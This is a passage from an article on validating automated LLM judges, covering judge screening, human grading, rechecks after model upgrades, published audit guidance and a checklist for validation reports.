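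Agreement among judges is more useful for narrowing the list of candidate judges. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, checked five judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students before asking any experts to grade. They looked for missing or constant scores, compared judges that run on local hardware with commercial ones, and tested for bias towards a judge's own model family. These checks uncovered practical problems, including cut-off answers.

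One of their rules needs care, though. A local judge remains a candidate if its agreement with the commercial judges isn't significantly different from their agreement with each other. A small, noisy sample makes this rule easier to pass, whereas the alternative annotator test requires evidence in the judge's favor. DeShong and colleagues say that only independent grading by experts, which they have not yet done, can validate a judge.

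Grading the hard dimension by hand may take less work than it seems. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, people can estimate the average to within about 0.2 points by grading 100 random outputs. The team can leave that dimension to people and keep the judge for the ones it grades well. Human grading is practical for comparing a few models, but not for training, which may need millions of scores.

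### Checking the judge after approval

A decision about a judge applies only to a particular model, prompt and type of answer. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind one judge lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers hadn't become worse. Rerunning the judge on a small set of human-scored answers after every change would help catch such a problem quickly.

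Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes. It has three parts:

- Score the same output several times, and treat large changes as a sign that the rubric may be too vague.
- Compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test items are good.
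- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and run at least two different models on the same output to detect changes in scoring.

This is sensible advice, but none of these checks reliably shows whether a numerical score ranks answers backwards. A team scoring a dimension that is hard to judge should therefore also compute the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human labels.

### What a validation report should state

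Many studies don't validate their judges at all. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) examined research on how well models express uncertainty, and found 61 papers that used an automated judge to decide whether answers were correct. Only 14 of them had checked the judge against people. A useful report would state:

1. **The judge and its use.** Give the model version, full prompt, settings and number of runs, and the decision that the scores will inform.
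2. **The annotators.** Describe their expertise, instructions and number per item, and whether they graded before seeing the judge's scores. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that an item may have several reasonable ratings, so the report should also say whether annotators had to choose only one.
3. **The sample.** Explain how the team selected the answers, which models wrote them, and which answers it used to tune the prompt.
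4. **Human agreement.** Report it separately for each dimension, and compare the judge with a typical annotator on equal terms.
5. **The ranking.** State which end of each scale is good. Give the rank correlation at the level of the decision, with a confidence interval, the number of independent prompts or models, and the number of ties.
6. **The level of the scores.** Give the average bias and a chance-corrected measure of agreement. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than $\kappa$.
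7. **Every dimension tested.** Include those with zero or negative correlations, and any that the team dropped.
8. **The test for the intended use.** For replacing annotators, give the winning rate and the allowance, and say when the team chose it. For flagging, give the precision and the share of known failures caught. For a reward, give the within-prompt correlation before and during training.
9. **The decision.** List the permitted and prohibited uses for each dimension, and the changes that would require a new validation.
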